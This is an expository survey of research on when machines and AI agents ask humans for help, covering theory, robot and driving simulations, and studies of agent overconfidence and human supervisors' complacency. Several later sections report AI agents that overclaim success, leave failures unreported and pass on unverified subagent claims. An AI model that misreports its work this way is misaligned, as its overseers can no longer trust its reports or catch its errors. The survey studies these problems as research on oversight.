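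The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The guarantee fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of belief the agent considers and w is the starting probability of the relevant disaster theory. If w is one in a million and the designer wants 99% assurance, the agent has to consider theories that cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter give no practical way to compute the agent's choices. Their safety guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but their results on its performance and how often it asks questions hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

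Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, present a simpler agent and show how quickly its questions decline. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. It yields to a mentor when the value it expects drops to −1 or below. This happens at the latest when it sees a chance of 2/(L + 1) that everything from now on will be worth −L. That chance is about 2% for L = 100 and about 0.02% for L = 10,000, so raising L has the same effect as raising the stakes.

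The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that the agent can learn strategies it might have overlooked. The share of time this takes shrinks towards zero. The expected number of handovers for safety stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If L = 100, the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of one in a million, and it values each step at 90% of the one before, the limit is about 14,000.

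The agent hands over to its mentor a limited number of times because it measures novelty by how short a rule would pick out the present moment. "The first time there is fog" is a short rule, and the number of short rules is limited. Most moments on an ordinary morning need a long one. With a larger L, the agent responds to longer rules as well, so it hands over more often. A larger L also protects against more than the first occurrence of a new event, because the agent leaves several early instances to the mentor before it will cause one itself.

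A mentor in this model only has to act safely herself. She does not have to recognise every dangerous proposal, as an operator answering requests for approval does. But the protection against an event ends once she has caused it often enough. For example, an operator who repeatedly takes the robot across in fog, and is lucky, can end the protection against crossing in fog.

Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and it avoids harmless new things as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem covers only events that one can detect from the agent's record of its observations and actions. If the robot's sensors don't register black ice, its record doesn't show when ice first appears, and pessimism does not help.

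### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a machine that can only carry out its usual policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is safe but teaches the machine nothing. They show that a machine that always acts on its first try, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from what the machine knows, no method can guarantee good results, because acting might always succeed or be disastrous, and the machine can't find out which without taking the risk.

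The positive result applies to a machine that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations. Such a machine can learn safely if its situations come from a fixed distribution and the results of acting change gradually as situations become less familiar. For example, a robot unfamiliar with heavy fog would stay at the kerb until somebody came.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a machine that gets information about the new setting in advance. It learns to imitate an expert from full demonstrations in one environment. From the new environment it gets only the sequences of situations that the expert passed through, without her actions. They prove that it can learn a rule that rarely stops it in the old environment and keeps its losses low in the new one until it stops. For the delivery robot, someone would have to foresee the fog and record some foggy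 journeys with the operator at the controls before sending the robot out in it alone.

### Asking less and asking when it matters

A machine can ask fewer questions and still save them for dangerous cases, unless it learns nothing from one situation about the next, as in Plaut and colleagues' negative result. In that environment, asking less increases the danger. In others, asking less and saving questions for dangerous cases can support each other. In the fog example, the robot that asks only in fog asks a thousand times less often than one under constant supervision and has no more accidents.

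If one crossing in 1,000 is foggy, the robot needs about 30 million crossings to collect 30,000 clean ones in fog, which would take more than 8,000 years at ten a day. It should therefore never stop asking in fog based on feedback alone. Because fog is rare, this adds an average of only one question per 1,000 crossings.

The conflict comes from the objective, or from the description of the world paired with it. A planner that counts only the burden on people gains nothing by asking about fog rather than a clear morning. It may even drop the question about fog first, because refusals and overrides make a person's involvement most burdensome when she is most likely to object.

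To avoid this, the objective has to include the harm that asking a person could prevent, on the same scale as the burden of asking. The system has to estimate that harm for the current situation rather than average it over fog and clear weather. It also has to account for the person's ability to notice dangers it can't detect, which the competence-aware model does not do. In situations unlike any it has met, it needs caution that doesn't decrease with success elsewhere, such as the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues or the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter. If its sensors can't distinguish these situations from familiar ones, none of this works, and only a fixed rule or an occasional random check can bring a person in.

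The theorems about asking for help also assume that the mentor's behavior never changes. At ten crossings a day, an operator who hears from the robot only in fog gets one request every hundred days. If she becomes slower or less careful between requests, the robot may need to ask on some clear mornings to keep her in practice. An objective that doesn't account for her skill would count those extra requests as waste.

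## Experiments on machines: how much human involvement remained

In theory, a system that learns from approvals stops asking for approval once another answer would not change what it does. Designers of competence-aware systems have measured how quickly this happens and how much human involvement remains afterwards. Nearly all their evidence comes from simulations in which a program takes the person's place.

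### The simulated delivery robot

In one test in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, a simulated robot repeatedly made the same campus delivery, passing crosswalks and going through blue, green and red doors. The meaning of each colour varied by building, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from the operator's responses. It started with its usual limits, which required manual control or prior approval at crosswalks and doors and allowed full autonomy elsewhere. The table gives the share of its actions at each level of autonomy.

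| Level of autonomy | First trip | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervision | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No human involvement | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

Supervised actions fell from half of the total at trip 25 to none at trip 100, and by then the robot had also stopped asking for approval. By trip 150, after about 275 feedback signals, it took 87.5% of its actions with nobody involved.

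Manual control made up 12.5% of actions on both the first and last trips, but the number of manual actions may have fallen. The percentages fit a first trip of 24 actions, with 3 under manual control, 11 needing approval and 10 taken by the robot alone, and a last trip of 8 actions, with 1 under manual control and 7 taken alone. Multiples of these numbers would fit too. If those are the real counts, the operator went from taking part in 14 actions on the first trip to one on the last. A shorter last trip is plausible because a robot that is refused approval stays where it is and has to use another action.

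The designers point out that learning added nothing to the operator's workload, because every signal was a by-product of help she was already giving. Most signals also came early, when she would expect to be busy.

A robot with more varied work learned more about the campus. When the start and destination changed at random, it used the best level of autonomy in about 95% of all situations by trip 150, compared with about 90% for the robot that repeated one trip. It came close to 100% by trip 450, after about 375 signals.

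### The simulated cars

The same paper's car had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. It needed fewer than 60 signals, most of them in the first 20 attempts, and ended up making the whole manoeuvre unsupervised. From then on it received no information from the person, so it could not learn the best level of autonomy for the 10% or so of situations it had rarely or never met.

In 2022, Basich and colleagues reported larger tests on a map of the area around Amherst, Massachusetts, using four simulated people. Each followed fixed rules, such as overriding a left turn when something blocked the view and a pedestrian was present, and otherwise answered at random. Three followed the rules 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The fourth began at 60% and improved by 10 points per trip, to represent someone getting to know the car. With all four, the car ended up using the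 best level of autonomy in every situation it could reach. The 80% person had to give roughly twice as many signals as the more consistent ones.

On one fixed route, the learning car needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its average trip cost well below that of a constantly supervised car. Across 100 random routes, the human effort required by the supervised car grew steadily, while that required by the learning car levelled off. In a separate overtaking task, the learning car needed just over 100 signals because the program required a lower override rate before allowing unsupervised driving.

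The car also changed where it drove. Basich and colleagues compared its first and hundredth trips on four routes, and by the hundredth it was avoiding the university and the centre of town. Its requests fell both because it learned where it could drive alone and because it stopped going to places where it couldn't. A log of requests would not distinguish these two causes, and a person supervising the car would see fewer and fewer difficult streets.

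In another set of tests, simulated people took over for reasons that the car's model left out. One took over in snow, another when a vehicle was waiting behind, and a third when the car hesitated. A car that could not represent these reasons learned to hand over control in much of the overtaking task, even when the person would have let it drive. A car that could add missing features to its model reached the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 signals. In these tests, a missing feature led to more human involvement. The tests did not cover rare hazards such as the delivery robot's fog, because the simulated people objected often enough for the car to notice.

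### What counted as success

In all of these tests, success meant choosing the level of autonomy that minimized the cost function, given how the simulated person responded. This is a fair way to test the learning procedure, which worked quickly even when the person answered at random a fifth of the time. But it is a poor test of safety, because a car could score 100% by matching a person with bad judgment.

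The simulations also left out the hazards that matter most for oversight, which are dangers missing from the car's own model of the road. At intersections, every manoeuvre succeeded automatically, so no override there prevented an accident. Snow made one simulated person nervous without affecting the car's driving. The overtaking task included crashes, which carried a very high penalty, but the designers gave the car the correct probabilities for how oncoming traffic would behave.

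The simulated people never became inattentive either. They were as likely to answer at random late in a run as early on, except for the person who improved, who answered perfectly from her fifth trip onwards. Nobody simulated a person who began carefully and then stopped watching, although real supervisors may well do this. Basich and colleagues had also begun testing on a prototype vehicle, but they report only that it was hard to specify a complete model for real roads, which is why they developed the method for adding features.

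### Calibrating a robot's requests for help

The simulated cars started with a correct model of their own chances on the road, but a real system has to estimate them. Many recent systems use a language model to plan, and a language model can assign a high probability to a wrong plan. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities without assuming they are accurate, by applying conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

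A kitchen robot told to put the bowl in the microwave might find both a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the right option in each. For each example they calculate a shortfall, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
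3. They choose a target, such as 85% success, and sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest. The threshold is the shortfall at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

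If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl. The right option drops out only if its shortfall is above the threshold, which should happen in at most about 15% of new situations. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. For a plan with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

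The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A worse model gives the right options lower probabilities, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. In the kitchen task, Ren and colleagues replaced the main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, while the share of cases in which the robot would ask rose from 67% to 86%.

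The method was tested on real robots, with a target of 75% for sorting toy food by a person's preferences and 85% for the kitchen.

| Task | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, with requests for help | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, with requests for help | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

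The robots met their targets for correct planning, but they needed a lot of human help. A simpler method that used the model's probabilities without adjustment asked for help 14 percentage points more often to get the same share of correct plans. Completion rates are lower than the rates of correct planning because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and a robot can still fail to carry out a correct plan, for example by dropping the bowl.

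With this method, more confidence leads to fewer questions only if the examples show that the confidence is justified. This partly answers the worry about confident machines, but the guarantee is an average over situations like the examples. A robot with an 85% target could fail every time in a situation that makes up 1% of its work and still meet the target. The guarantee would no longer hold if the robot moved to a kitchen unlike the ones in its examples. It also depends on the person always answering correctly, and Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

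### Agents that predict their own success

Conformal prediction needs examples of the same kind of work with known answers. Someone who gives a software agent an unfamiliar task rarely has them, and might instead ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how good such predictions are on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects that average 107 lines of code. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started, during it, and after seeing the finished code. They also tried a version in which the second agent had to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate.

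| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high. Scaling the estimates down would easily correct this if the agent had given higher ones to the tasks it went on to solve, but it hardly did. For a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the estimate made before the work was higher for the success 62% of the time with the GPT model, 64% with Claude and 53% with Gemini, compared with 50% for random guessing. Estimates made after seeing the finished code did slightly worse, at 58%, 55% and 51%, though with only 100 tasks these drops could be due to chance.

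Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewing agent. For a task about a browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success was initially 45%, because the agent would need to know an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After the reviewing agent saw the code, the estimate rose to 82%, but the code failed. Instructions to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. With the GPT model, the estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad code, so simply rescaling them would have worked better. With Gemini and Claude, they fell further for bad code, although again the sample was too small to rule out chance.

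Doubts during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. If a rule sent a supervisor only the work with an estimate below 70%, she would not see most of the failures.

### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

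An agent can weigh gains and losses correctly and still ask for human review too rarely if it overestimates its chance of success. Claude's predicted success rate was 61%, and its actual rate was 27%. Suppose correct code is worth 30 to the user, wrong code loses 10, and a human review subtracts 5 and catches every mistake.

| | By the agent's estimate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Submit without review | 0.61 × 30 − 0.39 × 10 = 14.4 | 0.27 × 30 − 0.73 × 10 = 0.8 |
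| Ask for a review | 0.61 × 30 − 5 = 13.3 | 0.27 × 30 − 5 = 3.1 |

The agent would submit the code, and the user would have been better off with a review.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found this pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered language models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. They picked the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' choices were close to the best ones given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

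The models had access to the results of their earlier contracts, so the experiment also tested whether failure corrects overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Even after failing half the time, every model still predicted that it would succeed more often than not. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at choosing which ones to accept.

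In the off-switch game, a machine becomes confident by learning about the person. These models were overconfident before they had any feedback, so a person who relied on them to ask questions would have been asked too few from the start.

Barkan and colleagues also had agents estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 longer software tasks. Most OpenAI models got better at distinguishing success from failure as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, mainly because their confidence gradually rose on tasks they eventually failed. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent to review it.

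Several other studies from 2026 also found that models overestimate their chances of success. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks he used, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77% but succeeded 31% of the time. Their estimates became better predictors of failure only near the end, when asking for help could save little of the work.

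*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found the most overconfidence on difficult tests and some underconfidence on easy ones. An agent that asks a human whenever its confidence is low would therefore ask too often about easy work and too rarely about hard work, where oversight matters most.

### Agents that choose when to ask

To know when to ask for help, an agent has to notice missing information as well as estimate its chances of success. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent could question a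 simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started working.

The table gives the results for the database tasks.

| Model | Pass rate with all the information | Pass rate when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
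| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps or passed more than 10% of the tasks. The pass rates overstate the problem for ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent could rarely pass by guessing. The share of gaps that models asked about is a better guide, and it was low even though asking carried no penalty and the simulated person was always available.

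The GPT models rarely asked questions and started work based on their assumptions. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. So many irrelevant questions could wear out a real user's patience and attention.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) looks at the same choice in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, using records of real human decisions. An agent makes a prediction and either acts on it or hands the decision to a person. Overconfident models acted on predictions when they should have handed the decision over. Underconfident models handed over decisions they could have made themselves, so they kept more human involvement than the task needed.

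### Whether newer models do better

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less overconfident. In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which used 1,140 short programming tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but more capable GPT and Llama models were not. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares predicted and actual success on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Predicted success was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, a frontier model, and 22 and 38 points too high for two small models. On a harder set of tasks, all three gaps grew by 2 or 3 points.

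*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer sign of change. Language models controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, and could declare at the end of an attempt whether they had completed the task. A hidden program checked the result. Each system made 75 attempts.

| System | Successes | Failures it reported correctly | Failures it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
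| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 14 of 20 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, with the researchers' software | 37 | 14 of 38 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 34 | 12 of 41 | 29 |

GPT-6 Astra failed less often than Opus 5 and reported a larger share of its failures, 70% against 37% and 29%. A person who relied on Astra's reports would have missed 6 failures in 75 attempts, compared with 24 or 29 for Opus 5. The sample is small, and Astra ran inside OpenAI's own software, which may account for some of the difference. Unreported failures are also harder to catch when they are rare, because someone who has seen a long run of accurate reports has less reason to check the next one.

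*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites published documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the problem in their recent models. Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on whether they falsely claim to have completed a task, and warns that Opus 5 may pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 was writing code.

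Developers can train models to estimate and ask better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions about real gaps. It then asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the confidence estimates themselves. A small model made six attempts at each of a series of simulated household tasks and stated its confidence at every step. The main part of its reward was

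1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest estimates. If the real chance of success is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 80% earns 0.54.

The average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, the trained model could tell tasks it would fail from tasks it would complete. It was much less able to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent could hand over difficult kinds of work before starting, but a person or an automatic check would still have to catch a familiar task that was going wrong.

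## Experiments on people who supervise reliable machines

In the simulations of delivery robots and cars, a program played the supervisor and usually supervised the hundredth trip as carefully as the first. Since at least 1950, psychologists have studied how well people maintain that level of care.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants and aircraft that run automatically until something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automating the easy parts of the job makes the difficult parts harder.

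Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She also takes over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

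An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades without frequent use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. An operator also needs to understand what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time.

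Bainbridge was also pessimistic about monitoring. She cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

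Bainbridge inferred most of this from scattered studies and her knowledge of real plants. Experimenters have tested her claims about attention, which can lapse within minutes, much more thoroughly than her claims about skill, which takes months or years to fade.

### Missing what the machine missed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

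For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its misses than people with the changing one. The drop in checking therefore seems to have come more from the routine's predictability than from how reliable it was.

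The effect disappeared when watching the systems was the participants' only task. They then caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that participants with several tasks could still notice misses but had moved their attention to the jobs that needed it, which is reasonable with a predictable machine until it misses something. The result also seems to conflict with the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited, although each session lasted only about that long. An operator who watches one delivery robot for half an hour may do well, but one who also answers the phone and dispatches other robots is more like the participants who missed things.

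People also differ, and some don't respond to failures they can see. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment in which students could let a machine sort characters into letters and numbers. The share of students who used it didn't fall after it failed. In a follow-up with professional pilots, a third kept using the machine the whole time it was failing. Gawron also describes a test of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring an automated system.

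### When the machine does more

Other experiments have compared machines that do more of a job with machines that do less. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them, from fields such as process control and aviation, and ranked the machines within each experiment by their degree of automation. A machine ranked higher if it did more within a stage of the work or took on later stages, which are, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

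The meta-analysis then correlated each outcome with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
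| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after a breakdown, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found no relation and one found an improvement. The method counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it can't show how large the losses were.

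The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown, although only two of the six experiments measured work after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of the situation. The meta-analysis found no middle setting that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

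Every level of autonomy in competence-aware systems except manual control falls on the risky side of this line. Even when a delivery robot asks before every crossing, it has already chosen to cross, and the operator only says yes or no. At none of the four levels does the robot report what it detects and leave the choice to the operator. The kitchen robot that asks its user to pick from a short list comes closer to this, but it still decides which options are on the list.

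### Drivers who looked and still crashed

A designer might try to keep people involved by making sure they watch. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each drove a car whose automation was highly reliable but still required supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

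Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the car or the bag. With only 76 drivers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

These drivers could see the obstacle, but Victor and his colleagues at Volvo Cars concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with it and didn't understand that they needed to act. The researchers recommend either building automation that doesn't rely on the driver or making it unmistakable that the system only assists someone who is still driving.

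A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between seeing and acting. Drivers supervising a self-steering car reacted later to hazards than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they were forced to. Automation did not consistently change when people first looked at a hazard. The only significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the researchers suspect it was a fluke.

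*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on where drivers look as mixed, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road. This disagreement matters less for oversight given Victor's result, because a system that tracks the driver's eyes would have rated those 21 drivers as attentive.

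### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Unlike drivers, people who supervise software agents can usually stop and think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI tools. Several described checking carefully at first and then less as the tool kept succeeding. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

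The researchers then ran a controlled study with 36 people who knew Python. Each person completed six tasks by asking an AI agent to write a function. Before submitting the code, they could read, edit and test it or question the agent. The code also had to pass automatic checks, and the researchers warned participants in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and which a comment pointed out. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements or failed on an unusual input.

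Participants readily dealt with the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. How many silent defects they fixed depended heavily on the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their first-round results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Task right after a visible defect | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

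Participants were usually confident in the code even when they missed its defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Seeing their first-round results didn't make these ratings more accurate.

Skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants who often delegated multi-step work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated it. The percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's view that the ability to check a process comes from doing the work. The study can't show whether delegation weakens that ability. One interviewee reported getting rusty at coding, but the study didn't test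 for this.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, although the longer time presumably includes the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke counts would therefore have been a poor measure of who was overseeing the agent. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish good checking from bad, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

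*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. A supervisor could then stop a damaging action, but would have to keep watch, which Bainbridge thought people couldn't do for long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people also have to find the unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. In the Python study, some participants ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

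### Handing the work back

Since the problem comes partly from having nothing to do, one remedy is to return the task to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), over three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. All groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes.

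In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group kept the automation throughout. Afterwards, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the control group. Doing the task by hand presumably reminded people what the engine display looked like when something was wrong and led them to start checking it again.

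The improvement lasted through the remaining blocks, but these took about 40 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would need periods of manual control over months of work. The second group's result suggests that designers could reserve these periods for people who need them. To do this, they would have to measure how well each person is monitoring, which requires knowing which failures that person missed.

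Switching between automation and manual control need not be disruptive. In another flight simulation, with 24 people who were not pilots, short cycles of automation helped performance, and there was no sign that performance dropped when a task returned to manual control. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, she recommended practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted it to teach general strategies for diagnosing problems.

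### Planting failures and varying reliability

Another remedy is to plant failures so that people expect to find some. The Python study came close to testing this with its visible defects. People checked better on the task right after a visible defect, but the benefit was gone after a single correct task. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained significant when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Across all tasks, people caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible one in that round.

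If the effect fades that fast, occasional tests would protect little against a rare hazard, because a test would help only if it came just before the real case. A system that recognises a situation as unfamiliar could time a test this way. For example, a robot waiting at a foggy kerb could show its operator a recorded crossing with a hidden car, tell her whether she spotted it, and then ask her about the real crossing. These studies did not test this approach, and it would not work for a car that needs its driver to respond within a second.

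Feedback on missed defects may not only surprise people but also help them fix more defects. The share of silent defects that people fixed nearly doubled after they saw the results of their first three solutions. But everyone saw those results, so the improvement may also have come from practice with the tasks.

Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. A test that plants an error can avoid some of this harm if the system blocks the error whatever the operator answers and says afterwards that it was a test, though the test still takes up the operator's time.

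The 1993 flight experiments suggest a third remedy, which is to vary the machine's reliability. People seem to keep checking a machine when they can't form a fixed idea of how reliable it is. But the routine that varied spent half its time at low reliability, where it missed more malfunctions, and few designers would make a machine worse half the time so that people would catch more of its errors. They could instead vary its level of autonomy, which means handing work back to people at irregular times.

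Some systems can avoid the problem. Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A delivery robot that stops at the kerb can give its operator ten minutes to look around. An aircraft or a car at speed can't give its operator that time, so it needs either an automatic response or a well-practised person.

### How far the laboratory carries over

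Most of these experiments used novices on simplified tasks for an hour or two. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, the participants were students. Three used experts in realistic simulations, such as air traffic control. The same trade-off seemed to hold there, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

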